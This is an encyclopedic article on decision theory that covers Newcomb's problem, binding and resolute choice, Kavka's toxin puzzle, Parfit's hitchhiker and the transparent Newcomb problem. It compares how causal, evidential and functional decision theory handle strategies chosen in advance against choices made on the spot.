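# Keeping or abandoning a precommitted strategy in Newcomb's problem and in mugging cases

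## What is the conflict between a strategy chosen in advance and a choice made on the spot?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in print in 1969. In it, an agent disposed to leave $1,000 on the table usually ends up far richer than one disposed to take the money. Several later problems also reward an agent for being disposed to make a sacrifice, but the time to make it comes only when nothing the agent does can still affect the reward. These problems raise the question of whether a rational agent should carry out the strategy (a rule for what to do in each situation it might meet) that looked best in advance, or do whatever looks best on the spot.

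In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record of forecasting such choices studied the agent and forecast what it would do. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. In Nozick's version, it also left the box empty if it expected the agent to let a random event decide, such as a coin toss. The agent knows all of this and knows that the contents will not change now.

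| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The case for each choice

The argument for taking both boxes considers each possible content of the opaque box separately. If the box contains the million, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more in either case, so it is said to dominate one-boxing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would leave the agent better off. Whatever she saw, she would signal that the agent should take both. The agent can therefore follow her advice without looking at the signal, or even having such a friend.

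The argument for one box starts from what the choice reveals about the prediction. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the agent makes. Then the expected payoffs are:

- one-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when p × $2,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, or p > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If its accuracy p is 0.95, the expected payoff is $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing.

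The cutoff depends on valuing every dollar equally. If someone values a million dollars only ten times as much as a thousand, and gets almost no value from a further thousand on top of a million, p has to exceed about 0.526, so the cutoff changes only slightly.

Gardner's 1974 *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's review of the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers trying to resolve the puzzle. Eighty-nine writers favoured taking one box, 37 favoured taking both, and the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, by contrast, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

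Defenders of the dominance argument expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes. Nozick said this in reply to the many one-boxing readers who thought the argument was an attempt to outwit the predictor.

Nozick also objected to letting the probabilities vary with the choice. In his example, a man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that causes both a fatal disease in the mid-thirties and a taste for scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because he reasons that this would make it likely that he lacks the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice changes what he should believe about his father but does not affect who his father was. Nozick concluded that dominance can hold even where the states are probabilistically linked to the acts, as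 long as the acts do not influence the states. He also cautioned, as two-boxers sometimes forget, that resemblance to a clear case is not enough to settle a hard one, and that whoever offers the parallel must also explain why the hard case seems harder.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Two theories of rational choice grew out of this dispute. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, given everything the agent already knows. It ranks an act A by

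V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S),

where S runs over the possible states of the world, P(S | A) is the probability of a state given that the agent performs A, and u(A, S) is the value of the outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. In the version due to the philosopher David Lewis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out, it ranks an act by

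U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K),

where K runs over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its act. The probability of K stays the same whichever act the agent considers, because the agent has no influence over which of these hypotheses is true.

In Newcomb's problem, EDT calculates expected value using p, the predictor's accuracy, so an EDT agent takes one box whenever p exceeds 0.5005. For CDT, let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the opaque box. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect this comparison, so a CDT agent would take both boxes even if it thought the predictor infallible.

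### The best strategy to have and the best act now

So far the only choice under discussion has been the one in front of the boxes. Go back to the morning before the predictor examines the agent, and ask which strategy it would be best for the agent to have when the examination comes. This is a different question, and a causal decision theorist has to answer it differently. The predictor reads the agent's psychology, so the agent's strategy is one of the causes of the prediction. Having the one-boxing strategy makes it likely that the million goes in, and here "makes" has its full causal sense. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the comparison looks like this:

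| | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a strategy, before the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 for one-boxing |
| As an act, with the opaque box full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 for two-boxing |
| As an act, with the opaque box empty | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 for two-boxing |

The top row contains the same numbers that EDT assigns to the acts, but now a causal decision theorist can accept them. CDT thus favours one-boxing as a strategy and two-boxing as an act, even though the payoffs and the agent's aims are the same in both cases. Some defenders of CDT accept this split. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. EDT favours one-boxing both as a strategy and as an act, but only because the agent cannot see into the opaque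 box before choosing.

Some of the readers who wrote to Gardner hoped to get both the million and the $1,000 by sincerely deciding on one box while the predictor was still watching, then changing their minds at the last minute. Nozick remarked that they gave the predictor too little credit. The predictor forecasts what an agent will do at the boxes, so an agent who plans to take one box but ends up taking both counts as a two-boxer. To earn the million reliably, an agent needs a strategy that ends in leaving the $1,000 behind.

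The best strategy and the best act conflict only when something in the situation responds to the strategy, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. A correlation between acts and states is not enough. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare Newcomb's problem with a case close to Nozick's gene, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. They imagine offering a CDT agent two irrevocable commitments: one to take a single box, effective before the prediction, and one never to smoke, effective before the cancer spreads. The agent would accept the first because it raises the chance of getting the million. It would reject the second because committing not to smoke has no effect on the lesion.

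### What "precommitment" can mean

Writers on these problems often say that the agent should "precommit", and they use the word for at least three things.

Binding fixes a future act so that the agent has no choice left when the time comes. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, models it as an extra option at the start, which lets the agent pick a whole course of action and skip straight to the outcome that following it would have produced. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, discusses a more physical account by the political theorist Jon Elster, in which an agent commits itself by acting now to reduce its later options. A bound agent facing Newcomb's boxes poses no puzzle about rational action, since it has nothing left to decide.

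An agent that resolves to take one box can still take both when it reaches them. Verbeek rejects the view that a genuine decision removes the alternative, because deciding would then be a perfect cure for weakness of will, and it isn't. On his account, a plan makes some options inadmissible but not impossible. Whether a resolution can help in Newcomb's problem depends on what the agent takes rationality to require. Meacham points out that willpower doesn't help an agent that follows standard decision theory. If its plan agrees with the theory, it would have acted that way anyway, and if the plan conflicts with the theory, an agent that carries it out has stopped following the theory. A CDT agent in front of the boxes therefore needs a reason to keep its resolution, and philosophers dispute whether there is one.

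An agent may also have a standing disposition that nobody chose. In many versions of Newcomb's problem, the agent first hears of the boxes after the predictor has finished its work, so it has no past decision to honour. The predictor acted on a brain state that would lead the agent to one choice or the other. Any argument for one-boxing therefore has to appeal to a strategy the agent *would* have adopted. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a theory of this sort, on which the agent can adopt the best predisposition at the moment of choice, without any earlier commitment.

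### Three ways of acting on a plan

Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956) describes two options for a person who expects to depart from a plan. They can precommit to their later choices or, if that isn't possible, choose the best plan they will actually follow. Later writers distinguish three types of agent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* introduces through the example of Ulysses, who must sail past the Sirens.

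A myopic agent, also called naive, starts whichever plan looks best now without considering whether it will later follow through. A sophisticated agent works out which plans it would abandon and chooses only among those it would carry out, as Ulysses does when he has himself tied to the mast. A resolute agent is free to deviate from its plan but carries it out because it adopted that plan.

Suppose a myopic, a sophisticated and a resolute agent all know that they will face Newcomb's problem. The first two follow CDT. The myopic agent plans to take one box, but then takes both and finds $1,000. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would also take both, so it binds itself to taking one box if it can, and otherwise expects $1,000 from the start. The resolute agent plans to take one box, does so, and almost always finds the million. Critics of resolute choice ask whether it makes sense to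 say that an agent freely chooses, all things considered, what it prefers less.

### Why this is not weakness of will

The Ulysses example is misleading in one respect, because the Sirens change what he wants. Verbeek retells the story with a Ulysses who walks home past his favourite bar, and distinguishes two problems he might foresee. He might go in against his own better judgement, which is weakness of will in the usual sense. Or his judgement might stay intact while his preferences shift, so that at the door he really prefers the beer to dinner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a common mechanism for such shifts, in which people discount future rewards so that they can come to prefer a small reward to a larger, later one once the small one is close. For example, someone sincerely plans to save for retirement but spends the money every payday.

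In Newcomb's problem, the agent wants as much money as possible both when it plans and when it stands before the boxes, and it can reason equally well both times. But its strategy can affect the contents of the opaque box only before the prediction is made, and nothing it does later can change them.

The usual defence of sticking to a plan therefore fails in Newcomb's problem. Verbeek's Ulysses may hold to his decision because he has grounds to distrust the judgement he will make at the door of the bar. An agent facing the boxes has no such grounds, since it still knows everything it knew when it made the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar division of opinion about other cases. Philosophers widely agree that reason should help people resist a temptation that would lead them step by step to an unacceptable end. They do not agree that it is rational to drink the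 poison in Kavka's toxin puzzle. In that puzzle, a billionaire pays someone for intending to drink something unpleasant, and the money arrives before the time for drinking it.

Counterfactual mugging adds an agent that already knows its strategy can only bring a loss this time. A predictor asks the agent for money after the agent loses a coin toss. After a win, the predictor would have paid the agent a larger sum, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay after a loss. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a small sum and offers or threatens something so large that even a minute chance of it dominates the expected value. Here the conflict is reversed, because the strategy is to refuse and the calculation on the spot favours paying.

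## If you know Newcomb's problem is coming, should you commit, and can the commitment last?

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that it will face Newcomb's problem on Friday. On Tuesday it can commit to a choice. The predictor examines the agent and forecasts its choice on Wednesday, then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty on Thursday. The value of a commitment depends on whether the agent makes it before or after Wednesday's forecast.

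### Binding before the prediction

On Tuesday the agent can still affect what the predictor will find. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, binding itself to one-boxing raises the agent's probability of getting the million from 0.01 to 0.99 and costs it the $1,000 in the transparent box. The net expected gain is $979,000, the same amount by which one-boxing beats two-boxing as a strategy, so a CDT agent should pay any price below that for a reliable way to bind itself. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit itself at this point should.

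An agent must bind itself before the predictor makes its prediction. Wednesday night is too late, even though the box is still empty, because the predictor will fill it according to the forecast it has already made. From then on, binding can only cost the agent the $1,000. The agent that would have paid up to $979,000 to bind itself on Tuesday would therefore want at least $1,000 to do so on Thursday.

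### A prediction made before the agent's birth

Meacham considers a predictor that makes its forecast before the agent is born. A CDT agent can't causally influence that forecast, even if it can commit itself at any point in its life, so it takes both boxes and almost always leaves with $1,000.

An EDT agent evaluates a commitment by what it indicates about the forecast. Given that the agent commits to taking one box, the probability that the predictor foresaw this is still 0.99, however long ago the forecast was made.

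| When the agent binds itself | Advantage of one box over both, by CDT | Advantage of one box over both, by EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | $979,000 | $979,000 |
| After the prediction, with the contents unknown | −$1,000 | $979,000 |

An EDT agent hardly needs to bind itself if the opaque box stays closed, since it would take one box anyway. Binding changes its choice only if it expects to learn the contents before choosing, and it has to bind itself before it learns them. Meacham also imagines an EDT agent that is certain from its very first beliefs what both boxes contain. That agent takes both boxes, and it never expected to do better by taking one.

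The early prediction also limits a well-known defence of CDT. In 2004 the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described agents that standard decision theory leads into disaster only because they cannot bind themselves. In one of their cases, Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple, one after another, and she loses her place in Eden if she accepts infinitely many. Each slice is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all. If she could bind herself, she would settle on a finite number. The philosophers blamed the situation, which puts agents without this ability at a disadvantage, rather than the theory. Their defence could cover a CDT agent that does badly in Newcomb's problem because it cannot bind itself, but not Meacham's agent, which can bind itself and still ends up poor.

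Meacham rejects the defence, arguing that a problem that lets the agent commit in advance is a different problem, and that succeeding in it does not excuse failing in the original.

The same limit applies to a CDT agent that can redesign itself. *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a CDT agent that writes the code for a successor that will play Newcomb's problem. The successor takes one box only if the predictor examined it after its creation. If the predictor relied on an earlier examination of the original agent, the successor takes both boxes.

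### Kavka's toxin puzzle

An agent that is warned but cannot bind itself can only intend to take one box. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) gives a reason to think that it may be unable to form even that intention.

A billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay them $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will reliably detect whether they have this intention. If they do, the money will be in their account by ten tomorrow morning. They are then free to change their mind and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

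The money is harder to earn than it looks. Kavka's character might plan to form the intention and drop it after midnight, but someone with that plan does not intend to drink. The billionaire's terms forbid creating a new reason to drink, such as signing a contract to donate everything they own to their least favourite political party if they don't. The terms also forbid hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. The character then remembers Newcomb's problem and looks for evidence that past winners were the people who drank, but either nobody has had the offer before or past winners drank less often than past losers. As midnight approaches, the character can only keep muttering "I will drink that toxin".

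Kavka concludes that an intention is not a command that people can give themselves at will. It is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act. The person has a million reasons to intend to drink and none to drink. Just as people cannot believe whatever it would pay them to believe, they cannot intend whatever it would pay them to intend. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument in steps, which in slightly condensed form are:

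1. By tomorrow morning I will have won the money or not, whatever I do in the afternoon.
2. So I will have no good reason to drink the toxin.
3. I will have a substantial reason not to drink it, namely the pain.
4. I recognise all of this tonight.
5. I cannot intend to do something if I rightly believe that I will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
6. So I cannot form the intention tonight, and I cannot win the money.

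A CDT agent that hears about the boxes on Monday is in much the same position. It foresees that leaving the $1,000 behind on Friday will gain it nothing, so by step 5 it cannot intend on Tuesday to leave it. *Examining boxing and toxin* (Goldstein 2003) describes the torment of a player who wants to be a one-boxer by temperament and then to have an unplanned change of temperament when it is time to choose. Such a change would help more in Kavka's case than in Newcomb's. The billionaire pays for the intention, so someone who sincerely meant to drink and then changed their mind would keep the million and stay well, whereas Newcomb's predictor would usually foresee the change.

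### Is drinking the toxin rational?

The philosopher David Gauthier, whose argument Levy reconstructs, rejects step 2. He compares whole courses of action. Intending to drink and then drinking brings a million dollars and a day of pain, while doing neither brings nothing. The first course is better and drinking is part of it, so drinking is rational. A person who understands this can intend to drink.

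It would be better still to form the intention and then not drink. Gauthier replies that nobody can plan to do this, because a person who plans to abandon an intention doesn't have it. He thinks a person should give up a plan only if carrying it out would leave them worse off than if they had never made it. Someone who forms the intention and drinks is far better off than if they had never formed it.

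Levy agrees that intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it is the better course, but denies that this makes the drinking rational. Gauthier rates a course by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative course. If acts are rated the same way, drinking is worse than not drinking. Levy therefore accepts that a rational course can contain an irrational act. Someone might benefit from believing that a good course makes all its parts rational, but that would not make the belief true. Levy's argument puts the burden of proof on Gauthier but does not quite refute him, since a defender of resolute choice can deny that acts and courses need the same test.

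Other defenders of drinking treat the intention as a promise to oneself. Levy answers that a promise made only to get rich creates at most a practical obligation. The promise was meant to serve the person's own interests, and by the afternoon those interests favour not drinking. Kavka allows an exception for people who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises, because that pride gives them a reason to drink.

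### What prevents the intention?

Other replies accept that drinking would be irrational and question step 5. *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele 1992) imagines Ted, who is convinced that an evil genius will make him drink any non-fatal toxin left near him. Ted has no reason to drink, but he is sure that he will, whether he intends to or not. He also never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it, and abandoning this one would gain him nothing. When the billionaire arrives, Ted can settle on drinking the toxin and collect the million. If this is possible, people can intend to do something they have no reason to do. According to Mele, the rest of us cannot form this intention because we are convinced that we will not even try to drink.

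Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, accepts the example but looks for the source of that conviction. The paper argues that people cannot intend an act if they believe they will have no motive that could explain their doing it. The motive need not justify the act, since people also form intentions they know to be weak-willed or bad. An ordinary person foresees no motive for drinking the toxin, while Ted has the odd motive that he has already formed the intention and has no reason to revoke it.

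Rudy-Hiller also points out that people sometimes form intentions for the sake of having them, for example when they settle a question early to concentrate on something else. So the difficulty cannot simply be that the billionaire pays for the intention instead of the act. Semerani (2025), in *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*, finds none of the usual explanations persuasive. People can intend things they have reasons against, and a reward for intending can be enough when they have no particular reason to do the thing. We still need to explain why such a reward is not enough when they have reasons against doing it.

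Some experimental evidence conflicts with Kavka's account of what an intention is. In *Toxic intentions*, Buckwalter and Turri (2024) ran three experiments based on the puzzle and found that the ordinary concept of intention does not require a reason for the act. Their results suggest that people consider intentions as voluntary as decisions. This counts against the claim that step 5 follows from what "intend" ordinarily means, but it does not show that someone who clearly foresees the afternoon could pass the scanner.

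Kavka's, Mele's and Rudy-Hiller's accounts all imply that a CDT agent that is certain it will take both boxes on Friday cannot intend on Tuesday to take only one. A resolute agent can form that intention because it treats having adopted the plan as a reason to carry it out. So unless something binds the agent to its choice, a commitment can last only if the agent already expects to have some reason or motive to keep it.

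### Carrying out a plan and making a decision

Binding avoids this difficulty because a bound agent needs no reason on Friday. Schwarz describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton. In front of the boxes, the automaton executes the plan without weighing its information and aims or making any decision. Schwarz therefore holds that a rational agent may end up taking one box, although no agent can rationally *decide* to take one.

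Schwarz makes this point in reply to students who favoured taking one box because committing to it would make the million likely. That argument supports binding oneself on Tuesday, which is where the $979,000 comes from. It does not support a decision on Friday, because a bound agent has no decision to make then. If the binding unexpectedly fails on Friday morning, the agent is free to choose again, but the contents of the boxes are fixed and the dominance argument applies as before.

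Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, reject such a sharp line between making a decision and carrying it out. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has left the club. In their view, a rational person's mental states fit together over time, and this coherence links the choice to the prediction through a common cause. They conclude that the standard argument for taking both boxes is mistaken. A two-boxer could reply that a golfer who has already hit the ball well loses nothing by dropping the club, and should drop it if someone offers $1,000 to do so.

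### Binding oneself in advance to problems one may never meet

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent gets no warning. It could still bind itself today to take one box in any Newcomb problem it might face, which Schwarz calls pre-emptive binding. If r is the probability that the agent will one day face the boxes and that the prediction has not yet been made, binding now has an expected gain of r × $979,000. If r is one in a million, the expected gain is about 98 cents.

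Readers discussing *can you control the past* on the forum LessWrong reached a similar verdict. In an invented dialogue, Alice suggests precommitting to one-boxing now, and Bob has no objection but thinks it isn't very useful because they are so unlikely to meet the problem. A reply adds that their commitment would not cover predictions made before they thought of it. The calculation also leaves out predictors that might reward a disposition to take both boxes, which is Schwarz's objection to the proposal.

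### Spohn's argument for one box

Schwarz attributes pre-emptive binding to Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012). Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, but he now argues that one-boxing follows from CDT itself. Two-boxers usually explain why they end up with less money by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, and Spohn came to find this answer self-pitying.

Spohn separates the act of taking the boxes from the decision that causes it, by which he means the whole state of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. He argues that the predictor's forecasts and people's acts must have a common cause, since they match and neither causes the other. In 1982 the philosopher Ellery Eells had proposed that an unknown factor influences both the forecast and the decision. If so, an agent that knows its own decision learns nothing more about the forecast from its act, so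 it should take both boxes. Spohn suggests that the common cause is the decision itself. Deciding on one box then brings about both the favourable forecast and the later act, so causal decision theory recommends deciding on one box.

In the familiar smoking case, cancer and the desire to smoke share a cause, so abstaining is pointless. Spohn changes the case so that the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. A rational person should then not have the desire, and so will not smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem resembles this variant.

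Spohn's account fits the toxin puzzle well, because the billionaire asks for a decision before midnight. Spohn counts people as decided only if they intend to stick to the decision and refuse to reconsider it. They decide to drink the toxin because the reward outweighs the illness, and the next day they drink it without reconsidering.

Newcomb's problem is harder for Spohn's account because the agent usually learns of the boxes only when standing in front of them. Spohn replies that the agent may have been committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. Similarly, most people already believe there are no polar bears in the African wild, though they have never considered the question. He says a rational agent has the commitment "simply by being rational", and the predictor has presumably observed its consistent rationality. Spohn admits this may be the weak part of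 his account.

Schwarz's reading is therefore only partly right. Spohn does place the commitment before the prediction, and a person who refuses to reconsider is close to Schwarz's automaton. But agents bind themselves because they expect that they would otherwise take both boxes. Spohn thinks a rational agent is already committed to one box, so he does not ask anyone to bind themselves. He thinks CDT supports this commitment once the decision is included among the causes, but Schwarz denies that anyone can rationally decide on one box.

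The difference matters for an agent that examines itself at the boxes and finds no standing commitment. Spohn says that a person who has not decided before midnight can afterwards only decide not to drink the toxin. By the same reasoning, an agent that first makes up its mind in front of the boxes should take both. Spohn's argument for taking one box also fails in Meacham's case, where the forecast is made before the agent is born. Spohn rules out backward causation, so the agent's decision cannot have caused the forecast. Their common cause would have to be something earlier, such as the agent's ancestry. The case then fits Eells's account, on which the agent should take both boxes.

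## Should you still take one box when you can see the money?

In the versions of Newcomb's problem discussed so far, the agent chooses without knowing whether the million is there. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The small box holds $1,000, and the large one holds $1,000,000 or nothing. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a version in 1978. Yudkowsky and Soares use a later version by Gary Drescher, in which the predictor fills the large box if and only if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw both boxes full.

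An agent that sees the million can leave with $1,000,000 or with $1,001,000. Most philosophers think it should take both boxes, and CDT and EDT agree. But agents that reason this way rarely see a million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that always takes both boxes finds the large one full only when the predictor has made a mistake. Compare it with an agent that is committed to one-boxing when the large box is full and takes the $1,000 when it is empty:

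- always taking both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000
- one-boxing when the large box is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Committing in advance to take one box is worth $979,010, and the commitment has positive expected value if the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 0.50025. Keeping it on the spot costs the agent $1,000 that it can see.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

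The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar predicament in 1984. In it, his car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he offers the only other driver nearby a reward for taking him home. He can pay only after they arrive, and a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the traveller is dying, the reward is $1,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy but cannot enforce payment. Being left to die is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

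*Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) lists the assumptions the story needs. The traveller cares only about getting home and keeping the money, and not about promises or gratitude. He cannot bind himself, and the driver cannot punish him for not paying. Under these assumptions, a CDT agent that has reached the city does not pay, because it sees nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent does not pay either, because it already knows it is safe, and learning that it had paid would only be bad news. In the desert, both agents foresee this, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there.

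Parfit's blush reveals what he believes he will do. Greene argues that this belief matters to the driver only as a clue to whether Parfit will actually pay, since a traveller might sincerely expect to pay and then change his mind. Greene makes the same point about a case from John Broome, in which a wolf will let a flock pass unharmed if it expects the shepherd to hand over his best lamb afterwards. The wolf can detect the shepherd's intentions, but they matter to it only as evidence of what he will do. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, by contrast, the billionaire pays for the intention itself.

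The hitchhiker's predicament then matches the transparent Newcomb problem at each stage:

| | Transparent Newcomb problem | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| What the predictor or driver forecasts | Whether the agent would leave $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full | Whether the traveller would pay $1,000 on reaching the city |
| Benefit if the forecast is favourable | $1,000,000 in the large box | Rescue, worth $1,000,000 |
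| What the agent knows when it chooses | The large box is full | It is safe in the city |
| Remaining choice | Leave or take $1,000 | Pay or keep $1,000 |

The expected payoffs match too. If a free rescue counts as zero and death as −$1,000,000, the expected payoff is −$10,990 for a traveller who would pay and −$990,000 for one who would refuse. Adding $1,001,000 to both figures gives $990,010 and $11,000, the same as with the boxes. Adding the same amount to every outcome does not change which strategy is better.

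Greene finds the same structure in everyday life, with a runner who is both the agent and the predictor. Someone who can't face their usual four laps of the park might get themselves out of the door by promising to run only three. But after three laps, running a fourth may seem best. If they foresee this, the promise doesn't motivate them and they stay at home.

Yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of how the stories are framed. Newcomb's problem makes people think of money left on a table, while the hitchhiker story makes them think of dying in a desert and betraying someone who saved their life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. But this also makes the hitchhiker story a weaker argument for one-boxing. If people want to pay because they value honesty and gratitude, their intuition doesn't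 apply to a traveller who values neither.

The cases can also differ in whether the agent has a chance to adopt a plan before the forecast. The traveller can adopt one while talking to the driver, and a resolute agent would then carry it out. An agent that first hears about the boxes when it is looking into them has no plan to carry out.

### Why EDT changes its answer

EDT favours one-boxing only when the choice is evidence about the large box's contents. An agent that can see the contents learns nothing more about them from its choice, so whatever it sees, it expects $1,000 more from two-boxing.

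*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents this as a diagram with two paths from the agent's choice to its payoff, one direct and one through what the choice reveals about the prediction. Seeing the contents blocks the path through the prediction, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. FDT still recommends one-boxing because it evaluates the agent's strategy without considering what the agent has seen. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this verdict to FDT's updatelessness rather than its unusual notion of causation, since an updateless CDT would also take one box.

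Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, treats EDT's change of mind as a defect. In his example, Mary can take just one box, which holds either $10 or nothing, or take it together with a second box that holds $1. The predictor is 90% reliable. Before she sees the contents, EDT values one-boxing at 0.9 × $10 = $9 and two-boxing at 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. Mary types her choice into a computer, then sees the contents before the game-master carries out her instruction. Whatever she sees, she now values two-boxing $1 more than one-boxing, as she knew beforehand she would.

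Arntzenius thinks new evidence should not reverse a rational person's preferences in a way they can foresee. Mary should follow the advice of a friend who shares her aims and initial beliefs but knows more, and her later self is in the same position as such a friend. A CDT agent's preferences don't reverse, because it rates two-boxing $1 higher than one-boxing both before and after looking.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an EDT agent facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. They find this alarming, since a rational agent should be able to ignore information it expects to be harmful. Arntzenius and the defenders of FDT agree that EDT responds badly to seeing the money, but Arntzenius would have the agent prefer two boxes from the start, while FDT has it still prefer one after seeing the million.

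### What the predictor asks

A strategy for the transparent problem has to say what the agent will do if the large box is full and what it will do if the box is empty. This gives four strategies, and which of them is best depends on the predictor's rule for filling the box. Under the rule used so far, the predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing a full box. It could instead ask what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, and put in the million if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 even then. With 99% accuracy, the expected payoffs are:

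| Strategy | Predictor asks about a full box | Predictor asks about an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| One box whatever it sees | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | **$990,010** | $10,990 |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | $10,010 | **$990,990** |
| Both boxes whatever it sees | $11,000 | $11,000 |

If the predictor decides whether to fill the box by predicting what the agent would do on seeing it empty, an agent that sees the million should take both boxes even under the strategy that looked best in advance. The conflict arises when the agent sees an empty box. Under the same strategy, it must leave the $1,000 and go home with nothing, even though it can see that the million is not there. An agent with this strategy finds the box empty only when the predictor has made a mistake, which happens one time in a hundred. Critics of FDT use a harsher case of this kind, known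 as Bomb, in which the agent would have to accept its own death.

A predictor might also forecast what the agent will do, instead of what it would do if it saw, say, a full box. A correct forecast can be impossible when the agent reacts to what the predictor has done. Suppose an agent takes both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty. If the predictor forecasts that the agent will take one box, it fills the large box and the agent takes both. If it forecasts that the agent will take both, it leaves the large box empty and the agent takes only that one. Meacham excludes such agents from the game.

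An agent with the opposite strategy, taking one box if the million is there and both if it isn't, makes either forecast come true. Meacham assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty for this agent. Committing to take one box on seeing the million is then worth almost nothing, because the agent hardly ever sees it. To get the million, the agent must also be willing to leave the $1,000 when the other box is empty. "Take one box even if you can see the money" is therefore good advice for some predictors, bad advice for others and incomplete for a stingy one.

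### The argument from wealth

The best-known argument for one-boxing is a question to two-boxers: "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?", as Gibbard and Harper worded it. The principle behind it, as Meacham states it, is that if people who follow one decision theory can expect to be richer than people who follow another, that is some reason to prefer the first theory. When the large box is closed, the principle favours EDT over CDT, and both sides agree that one-boxers end up richer.

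Gibbard and Harper replied that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Meacham finds this reply consistent but unsatisfying, because a defender of EDT will say that an act that reliably brings a reward in advance is the rational one. Yudkowsky and Soares say the reply assumes what it needs to prove.

Some defenders of one-boxing accept that a problem can be rigged in favour of a particular theory. For example, a predictor might enrich only the people who follow "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Their wealth would not be evidence for the theory. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act it forecasts, not to the reasoning behind it, so an agent can earn the million by predictably taking one box for any reason.

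In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) reads Gibbard and Harper's reply more charitably. On this reading, the predictor rewards an act that happens to be irrational, not irrationality as such. A defender of CDT should then accept that rational agents end up poorer in Newcomb's problem.

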